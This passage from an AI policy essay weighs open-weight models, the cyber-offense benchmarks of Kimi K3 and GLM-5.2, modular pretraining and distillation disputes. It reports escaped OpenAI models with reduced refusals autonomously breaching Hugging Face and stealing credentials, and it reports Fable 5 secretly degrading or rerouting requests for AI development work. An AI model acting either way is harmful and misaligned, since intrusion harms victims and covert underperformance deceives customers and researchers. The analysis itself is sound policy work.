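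This was a practical problem by the time Amodei's post appeared. Latent Space (2026) reported that Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights and that the model had outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, which handles the requests that Fable 5 blocks, in several independent tests. General ability isn't the same as hacking ability, and these results don't show that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5. But they do mean that the best open-weight model was Chinese, so an American developer could publish a quite capable model without giving attackers much they didn't already have.

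Amodei did not say what should happen in that case. His "public good" remark covers only open-weight models without dangerous abilities, which is why Alexander called it "ambiguous". Alexander wrote in August that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, that month, and Anthropic later described it in an analysis as having such abilities.

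Anthropic has some good replies. Two models that find the same easy bugs may differ greatly on hard ones, and a model that adds nothing to an attacker's hacking tools could still be the first that is useful for making a biological weapon. Publishing the weights of the world's most capable model would also remove the lead that closed models have over open ones. Alexander estimates this lead at about six months and thinks it would give people time to prepare for dangers that appear first in closed models. These are much stronger reasons to hold back a model that is ahead of everything people can already download than to hold back one that only matches the best of it.

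A regulator that always compared a model to what is already available would also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Once one company had published a dangerous model, the regulator could never refuse another like it. Anthropic's October draft avoids this by setting the limit at a fixed amount of harm. Under that limit, though, a judge could block an American open-weight model while people kept downloading a Chinese equivalent. Anthropic would then be asking the judge to ignore the comparison Anthropic relied on when officials restricted Fable 5. It could justify this by arguing that the comparison suits small flaws and the fixed limit suits possible catastrophes, but it has not done so.

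### Three separate questions

Whether Anthropic contradicted itself is a separate question from whether it should have signed the letter and whether it was acting in its own interest, though critics often treat the first as settling the other two. On contradiction, Anthropic has the better case. One can consistently believe that the government may block a dangerous release, that it had too little evidence against Fable 5, and that developers should test powerful models before publishing weights they cannot recall. Critics can point to a fairly serious gap in Anthropic's position, though not a contradiction. The company defended its own product by pointing to the availability of other models, and it has not explained how far that argument extends to open ones.

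The refusal to sign was also reasonable. A signature normally endorses a letter's reasons as well as its requests, and Amodei disagreed with the signatories about safeguards and about who benefits from broad access. Signing would also have been harder for Anthropic to defend than for OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two companies' proposals for regulation from that June. Anthropic's would let the government "block or reverse" releases that failed testing, while the evaluator in OpenAI's could not block a release. If Anthropic had asked Congress for that power and then signed a letter against restricting open models, critics could have accused it of inconsistency.

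Google and OpenAI signed even though they still depend on closed models, as Axios pointed out, and neither seems to have found the wording too strong. The signatories had hedged their claims about safety, and Amodei objected to none of their requests. Anthropic could still have signed and published its reservations. Once it decided not to sign, it could have explained why on the first day, before others spent a weekend offering their own explanations for its silence.

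Anthropic's position is convenient. In June it argued for keeping its most profitable kind of product on sale, and in July it declined to support free competitors to that product. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy", and The Next Web called the distinction Anthropic could draw both coherent and "extremely convenient". The convenience alone doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, but it gives outsiders good reason to examine where the company has left its standard vague. The most important question it has left open is whether a regulator should judge an open-weight model by what it adds to the tools attackers already have, which is how Anthropic asked officials to judge Fable 5.

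## Whether open weights help defenders or attackers more

A regulator that judged an open-weight model by what it adds to attackers' tools would also have to consider what it adds to defenders'. The July letter's signatories treat broad access as a help to defenders, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain the advantage. Supporters of open weights usually argue from cybersecurity, and their best-known example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei argues from biology, and the answer may well differ between the two fields.

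### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out over a weekend. The system got in through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters. It accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

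The disclosure confirms the main points of the Nvidia alliance's account. Commercial models blocked the requests, and staff used GLM-5.2 instead to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. They had to separate the harmful steps from decoys, and finished in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

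The Next Web said the tools that refused were American, though Hugging Face did not name any providers. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than the alliance later did. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

OpenAI (2026) later identified its escaped models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it had been testing with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that protect the public versions. Closed models therefore carried out the attack and an open one helped investigate it, which fits the argument for open weights well.

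But OpenAI shut down its prototype, which nobody could have done to a downloaded model. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted defenders more access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to do the same analysis with a closed model, although it would have had to send the attacker's data to OpenAI. The incident is also limited evidence about defence in general, because GLM-5.2 read a log after the attack and did not find or repair the flaws that let the attacker in.

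### How capable open models are at hacking

GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators partly because it rarely refused their requests. A week before the disclosure, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had documented the same tendency (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name). The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose. An attacker who leaves out the motive would get the same cooperation as Hugging Face's staff.

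CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate with a different method. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven months on the longer attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

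Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, but users can afford many more attempts at that price, which helps a small company checking its own network as much as it helps a criminal.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In ExploitBench, the model is given a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. In The Last Ones, it starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and attempts an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The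 table's American average for ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, attacks that could run any code on the target, out of 41 | No figure | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
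| The Last Ones, complete attacks in ten attempts | No figure | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Small differences in these scores mean little, because CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%. But the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is far too large to be noise. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this. It found Kimi K3 clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but Kimi K3 had no verified successes on the company's harder set of challenges.

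The most worrying result is that Kimi K3, whose weights can be downloaded, once completed the attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, was the first model to do so, in April. Kimi K3 followed about three months later, though it was much less reliable. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. The simulation is easier than most real targets because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through the network.

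The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the table compares raw ability rather than what a customer would get. A criminal may get more help from an open model that scores 32% and complies with a request than from a closed one that scores 76% and blocks it.

### Who benefits from the lag

AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as preparation time, which defenders can use to repair flaws, as Glasswing's partners do. But somebody has to write each repair and users have to install it, so four to seven months is not very long.

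Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, again with safeguards disabled. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models with comparable skills would arrive in roughly the first half of 2027. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 falls at the slower end of that range. The projection is only a rough guide, because AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the biggest recent jumps.

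Preparation time also favours the defenders a closed lab has chosen to admit. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. A volunteer who maintains old software is unlikely to have a place in Glasswing, and may find a somewhat weaker model that anyone can download more useful than a better one that requires an application.

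None of these tests settles which side gains more, because both sides find flaws and write exploits. Testing can show what a model is able to do, but not how many hospitals will install fixes in time or how many criminals will use the model instead of learning to hack. This is a problem for Amodei, who wrote that rigorous pre-release testing should answer such questions. To answer them, researchers would have to compare real break-ins and fixes before and after a release, and separate the model's effect from everything else that changed.

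On the evidence so far, the signatories' claim is plausible for models like GLM-5.2. Hugging Face benefited from that model, and the most capable attackers could probably do better already. The claim is harder to defend for an open model that can break into a reasonably secure network unaided while many networks still have old flaws.

### Why biology may be different

A software company can write a fix, test it and send it to millions of machines over the internet. Amodei argues that no defence against a new virus can spread that quickly. Scientists have to develop a vaccine and test it on people, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to most of the population. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the virus then spreads by itself.

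Anthropic published Amodei's estimate that defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". This is a little pessimistic about vaccines, but this half of his argument is strong. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Eleven months is a long time in a pandemic, and vaccinating whole populations took much longer. AI may shorten the design stage, but it will do less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing.

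The other half, that a capable model could make the attack quick, is less certain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives it some support, finding that AI models outperform people with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Expert advice of that kind used to be hard to get. However, the finding covers AI models in general. A beginner would also have to obtain the materials and do difficult practical work without mistakes, which scores on questions and protocols don't measure.

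Evidence about open-weight models in particular is thinner in biology than in cybersecurity. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability on biological and cyber tasks.

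Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals, so how often it refuses matters less than how much it knows. SaferAI's estimate of ability is therefore the more important of its two findings. The cyber results can't replace that estimate, because AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities.

Openness also seems to offer less to defenders in biology. Millions of people look after computers, and an AI company can't vet them all. Far fewer develop vaccines or monitor outbreaks, and most work for universities, companies or public agencies that could confirm their identities to a closed provider. Some would still want an open model, for instance to keep patients' data on their own machines or because their country has no access to American services. But these benefits are smaller than those in cybersecurity, and the possible harm is much larger. Amodei's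 example is a good reason not to assume that what holds for software holds for biological viruses, though it does not show that attackers will win in cybersecurity.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a developer could remove dangerous abilities from a model before publishing it, the loss of control afterwards would matter much less. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026, before publishing the weights.

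Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising as training continued. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company attributed this to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

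It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
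| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But additional training had raised its score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still a far better hacking tool than the one it replaces.

There are two likely reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. Writing an exploit also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve.

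Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model, while the version without the removal would have scored above it. Maier adds that Moonshot also ranked the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is less reassuring, since those closed models come with classifiers and monitoring that downloaded weights lack.

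Moonshot may have had reasons besides safety. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports that a week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools for finding vulnerabilities. The company can hardly have trained a model in response within a week, but it may have expected the rules.

The comparison is valuable whatever the motive, because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without such a change. But Moonshot was testing its own product. The two scores measure what the model can do as downloaded, not how easily someone could restore the missing skills by training it on security material.

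### Filtering a model's training data

Moonshot made its changes late in training. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data from the start. Further training can undo a model's refusals, but it cannot bring out knowledge the model never learned.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 studies which found that filtering training data works fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of open-weight models and found that the removed abilities were hard to bring back. Chen and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, an attacker with enough of the missing material and enough computing power should be able to restore part of a removed ability.

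Another drawback of filtering is that a developer has to train separate models to offer one version with dangerous knowledge and one without. A developer may want both because the knowledge that helps somebody make a weapon also helps researchers make vaccines.

### How modular training works

Roland and colleagues propose a way to avoid that drawback in the research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei cited in July. Two of the eleven authors work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power.

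In each layer of a language model, the researchers placed several small modules beside the main block of shared parameters, one for each sensitive subject. General text trains the shared parameters as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module switches on and always learns from it, but the shared parameters learn from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module. During training on general text, a random module sometimes switches on too, so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without it. The developer can later delete the virology module and should be left with something close to a model that never trained on the virology papers.

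To measure this, the researchers used a compute ratio. They checked how well the modular model predicted text on a subject, and then how much of an ordinary model's training it took to reach the same level:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match the modular model ÷ the ordinary model's full training

If an ordinary model matches it after 60% of its training, the ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes.

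The first experiment used very small models and two million children's stories, with story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. The modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic it scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. Neither score was near zero, probably because predicting a story depends largely on knowing English.

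The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers trained models of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The modular model again came close to matching filtering. They then tried to restore the removed subjects by training the model on a small sample of the missing texts. The subjects were about as hard to restore as in the filtered models. A rival method that makes a finished model "unlearn" a subject did much worse, and the extra training mostly reversed it.

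Modular training beat filtering when only half the data had labels. Filtering missed many of the sensitive texts, and its ratio for removed subjects rose to 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. This matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. The researchers think that once a module begins to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled texts on that subject.

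The researchers also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal was more effective in larger models. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model they trained, and they trained each of the biggest models only once.

### What modular training would change for open weights

Modular training costs about as much as filtering for a developer that wants to publish one model without dangerous knowledge. It saves money for a developer that wants to sell a complete model to vetted customers and publish a reduced one, because one training run produces both. That might appeal to a mainly closed lab. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before an open release.

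These results don't yet show that an open model can be made safe. The researchers measured how well models predict text, which is a reasonable sign of ability but doesn't show whether someone could use the model to attack a network. Their attempt to restore the removed knowledge used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than a determined group could collect. They also did not study the effect of further training to follow instructions or carry out tasks. Moonshot saw hacking ability rise during that kind of training, so a model stripped of its cybersecurity module could relearn some of the skills from coding exercises.

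For that reason the method may suit biology better than hacking. A model can be very useful to a programmer without specialist knowledge of dangerous viruses, though that knowledge overlaps with other subjects. Writing exploits is much closer to ordinary coding, and Moonshot's small reduction suggests that the two are hard to separate. The modular experiments don't resolve this, because their cybersecurity texts were research papers, not practical hacking exercises.

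Removing the knowledge would also weaken the argument that open models help defenders. Hugging Face needed a model that understood attack commands, and one without that knowledge might have been little help with the log. Defenders would have to apply to the developer for the complete version, as they already do with Glasswing. The loss would be smaller in biology, where fewer defenders depend on open models.

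## Chinese models, distillation and Anthropic's commercial interest

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training on the answers its developer sells. Anthropic says Chinese labs have done this to Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic therefore has a commercial grievance against several of the companies whose open-weight models American businesses use.

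### How distillation through a paid service works

A lab that wants its model to get better at repairing software can let the model attempt thousands of problems, check the results and train on the attempts that worked. That takes a lot of computing power, much of it used on failed attempts, and someone has to write the problems and a way to grade the answers. If the lab sends the problems to Claude instead, it gets back worked solutions, most of them probably good, and can train its own model to imitate them.

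Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes other ways a lab can use Claude to train its own model. Claude can invent tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the model's attempts. It can also write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, so that the model learns the steps as well as the result.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that all this work runs on American servers, which leaves a Chinese lab's own scarce chips free for other uses. Once one Chinese lab has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

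The answers are also cheap. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026), so if an average answer is 2,000 tokens, ten million answers cost about $1 million. Long coding questions could multiply that bill several times, but Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. Distillation doesn't replace the rest of training, however, because a lab still needs a good model of its own before it can learn much from a better one.

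Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the labs get around this through resellers that run networks of fake accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic accused three labs in February 2026 and a fourth, Alibaba's Qwen lab, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June.

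| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning and long tasks |

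Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the first three labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* gives nearly 25,000 for Alibaba. Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt.

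The February accusations are fairly specific. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Other American companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. But Anthropic described its records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

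The figures also vary too much to support one conclusion about all Chinese labs. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February accusations. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1%, and its 150,000 exchanges can explain only a small part of how it built its models.

Anthropic argued that people were wrong to take the Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that chip controls had failed, because much of that progress came from distilling American models. That may be true, but it makes Anthropic's case for chip controls hard to disprove, because Anthropic can attribute any Chinese success to distillation. According to Asia Times, Anthropic used the June letter to ask Congress to penalise the companies responsible, close loopholes in the chip rules and help AI companies share intelligence.

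### Whether Moonshot used Fable to build Kimi K3

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop the model. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said the company had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, a separate charge about export controls on chips.

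Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied the distillation charge, apparently a day before Kratsios's post, and credited the model's performance to three technical innovations. One is probably MuonClip, a method Moonshot had already published for adjusting a model's weights during training. Asia Times calls it "Moon Clip" and describes it as a filter that admits only Moonshot's own data. Such a filter would bear directly on the charge, but MuonClip has nothing to do with where the data came from. The other two innovations concern how a model handles long texts and passes information between its layers. All three could be real and important even if Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers.

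Kratsios published no evidence with his accusation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He may have meant deliberate hidden signals or telltale phrases. Phrases would be weak evidence, because text written by Claude is common on the internet and a lab can collect it without opening an account.

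Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before launching Kimi K3, which limits how much Fable could have contributed. That is too short to account for the main training of such a large model, but long enough to collect material for the final stages. At the pace Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, Moonshot could have gathered more than 11 million answers in 18 days. Some of them might have come from a weaker model, since Fable 5 launched with a classifier that looked for distillation and diverted suspicious requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

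In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the charge in a joint advisory. ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation* reports that they accused Moonshot of taking significant amounts of data from Fable to help train Kimi K3. The agencies also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Caixin Global (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity.

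A formal finding by three agencies carries more weight than a post on X. But the agencies also called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported, and the volume they gave isn't enough to show that. They counted billions of tokens since late 2024, while a large model trains on trillions. Distilled answers can still matter far more than their share of the data suggests, because labs use them late in training to teach particular skills. Measuring their effect would require training the same model without them.

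Moonshot therefore plausibly distilled Fable, and it probably distilled earlier Claude models if Anthropic's February account is accurate. The public evidence does not show that most of Kimi K3's ability came from distilling either Fable or the earlier models.

### What became of the sanctions threat

When Bessent threatened sanctions in July, he said the government would look into the matter within days or weeks. The government appears not to have imposed any by early December. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees were still recommending that it "impose costs on illicit extraction".

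One obstacle was that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, in which no chip or file of weights changes hands, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June. Just Security published a proposal to get around this gap by putting the companies on the Entity List and writing a new sanctions order under the president's emergency economic powers. An April White House memorandum had already classed hostile distillation as a national security threat, so officials had some basis for acting.

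Diplomacy probably mattered more. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping on 24 September, after talks between the two governments on AI. Stan reported that the administration had already held back from blacklisting DeepSeek in June to avoid friction with Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to take "all measures necessary" in response to sanctions (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET at Georgetown University). The September advisory punished nobody, but it gave American labs advice on detecting and limiting distillation.

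### Common practice and pirated books

The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies distil Chinese models too. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early data for the later stages of training its Inkling model. It released Inkling on 15 July, a day before Kimi K3 came out.

Anthropic objects to fake accounts, broken terms of service and access from a country where it does not sell. It does not dispute that distillation is normal. Thinking Machines did not need fake accounts, because anyone can download Kimi K2.5. The two cases differ in how each company got access, though the training technique is much the same.

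Critics also object that Anthropic itself settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, Axios reported in July. In June 2025 the judge in that case had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic was not entitled to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction between distillation as a legitimate technique and illegitimate ways of getting the material for it. By that standard, both the fake accounts and Anthropic's use of pirate sites were wrong.

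The settlement doesn't excuse Moonshot, but it makes Anthropic a poor spokesman for the principle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader criticism that would apply even without the piracy. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he found the accusations ironic because Anthropic had trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. Anthropic can answer that its customers agreed to its terms, whereas someone who posts a page online has no contract with the companies that use it. That legal distinction will not persuade many writers that Claude's answers deserve more protection than the text it was trained on.

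### Fable 5's limits on AI development work

Besides banning accounts, Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers. In June it took a related measure, launching Fable 5 with hidden limits on AI development work. It disclosed these limits on page 13 of the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model.

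Accounts differ on how the limits worked. Understanding AI reported that the system lowered the quality of the answers, while Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, writes that it quietly passed the requests to Opus 4.8. In either case, the customer would have paid for Fable 5 and unknowingly received something worse.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and wrote that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser who later doubted the motives behind the June order, called the policy "shockingly hostile". Others worried about its effect on academic work. A researcher measuring Fable 5's abilities, for example, might unknowingly publish a score for a deliberately weakened model.

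Secrecy had a practical purpose. A rival that knows Anthropic has blocked a request can reword it or use another account, while one that receives a slightly worse answer may train on it. But Anthropic could not do this to disguised rivals without sometimes misleading honest customers, and its classifiers were making many mistakes in launch week.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after the launch but kept the restriction. It is harder to defend on safety grounds than the restrictions on hacking or biology, because building a competing model is not necessarily dangerous. Both articles treat it as aimed mainly at Chinese labs, but it also covered American competitors and university researchers.

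### The competition from cheaper models

Customers have a strong reason to consider Chinese models, which are much cheaper. A million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5, while Fortune gives prices of $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Fable 5 was still better overall and led Kimi K3 on 22 of 35 shared tests, according to Asia Times, though Kimi K3 did better on long coding tasks. Many jobs do not need the best model. DoorDash gave what its technology chief called "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2.

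Zhipu also used the June shutdown to promote GLM-5.2 as reliable, according to The Next Web. That argument is sound for a company that downloads the weights, but weaker for one that buys access to Zhipu's own service, which the Chinese government could cut off just as Washington had cut off Fable 5. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

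The two committees had opened their investigation in April and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere. According to Smalley, these companies used Chinese models for customer support, coding and inventory work. The chairmen concluded that no American open-weight model offered comparable performance at the price customers wanted. They suspected a Chinese strategy of selling at a loss, with state support, until foreign customers depended on the models. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

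Their 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The American open-weight programme they want would give Anthropic new low-priced competitors, while their proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would remove some existing ones.

So far Anthropic has lost little revenue directly to Moonshot. Moonshot's financial adviser put its recurring revenue at more than $200 million a year, which is less than half a percent of what Anthropic reported in May. That figure understates the competition, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay Moonshot nothing. The greater threat is to Anthropic's prices. If an open model can do most of a customer's work, Anthropic has to charge less or keep producing models that are clearly better. Distillation makes the second option harder because it helps rivals catch up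 sooner. Investors will want to know which option Anthropic will take as it prepares to sell shares.

### How each policy would affect Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's policy proposals differ a good deal in how they affect its business, though critics tend to treat commercial interest as a single motive behind all of them.

| Policy | Anthropic's position | Likely effect on its revenue |
|---|---|---|
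| Chip controls on China | Supports | Gain: slower rivals, and almost nothing to lose |
| Penalties for covert distillation | Supports | Gain: a longer lead over rivals |
| Mandatory testing of capable models | Supports | Mixed: possible delays, but a heavier burden on open rivals |
| Ban on American firms using Chinese open models | Opposes | Gain, shared with other American labs |
| General ban on open-weight models | Opposes | Larger gain: American open models go too |
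| Orders like the one in June | Opposed | Loss: its best products go offline |
| Not selling Claude in China | Its own policy | Loss of a large market |

Chip controls cost Anthropic very little because it doesn't sell chips and doesn't sell Claude in China. Nvidia, which led the campaign for the July letter, would bear much of the cost. Penalties for distillation are even more clearly in Anthropic's interest. It would lose only the revenue from the fake accounts, which at the prices above is trivial for a company of its size. A company that cared only about money would support both measures, so Anthropic's support for them reveals nothing about its motives.

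Testing requirements could help or hurt Anthropic commercially. The company already tests its models at length and can spread the cost over tens of billions of dollars in sales. But a failed test could delay a product, and every week offline is expensive because Anthropic earns nearly all its money from its newest models. Anthropic's advantage over competitors comes mostly from how the rules treat safeguards that open-weight developers cannot maintain.

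Anthropic's position on the ban on Chinese models is more informative, because the company opposes a policy that would probably make it money, as Amodei came close to acknowledging in July. The gain might be modest, since a business that pays $4.40 for GLM-5.2 is unlikely to switch to a model that costs $50. It would probably look first at smaller Claude models, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, or American open-weights models. Still, some of that spending would reach Anthropic, and the ban would ease the downward pressure on every developer's prices.

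His opposition is some evidence, though not very strong, that he means what he says about security. He stated it after a weekend of criticism, when supporting a ban would have angered customers and most of the industry. Axios had already reported that the White House was defending open models while it targeted Chinese distillation, so a broad ban was looking less likely. Anthropic also had less need for a ban if it could get chip controls and penalties for distillation, which would weaken the same Chinese competitors without taking a popular product away from American businesses.

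Anthropic's refusal to sell in China is better evidence, because it loses the company revenue and the company could reverse it at any time. The refusal also has a commercial benefit, since open sales would give Chinese labs easier access to Claude's answers. But the labs were getting those answers anyway, and Anthropic was also giving up every other customer in China.

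## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

Anthropic also lost a large customer in the US. In 2026 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) excluded Claude from its systems after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. Anthropic sued in San Francisco, where it won, and in Washington, where it lost. Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws.

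### The contract and the two limits

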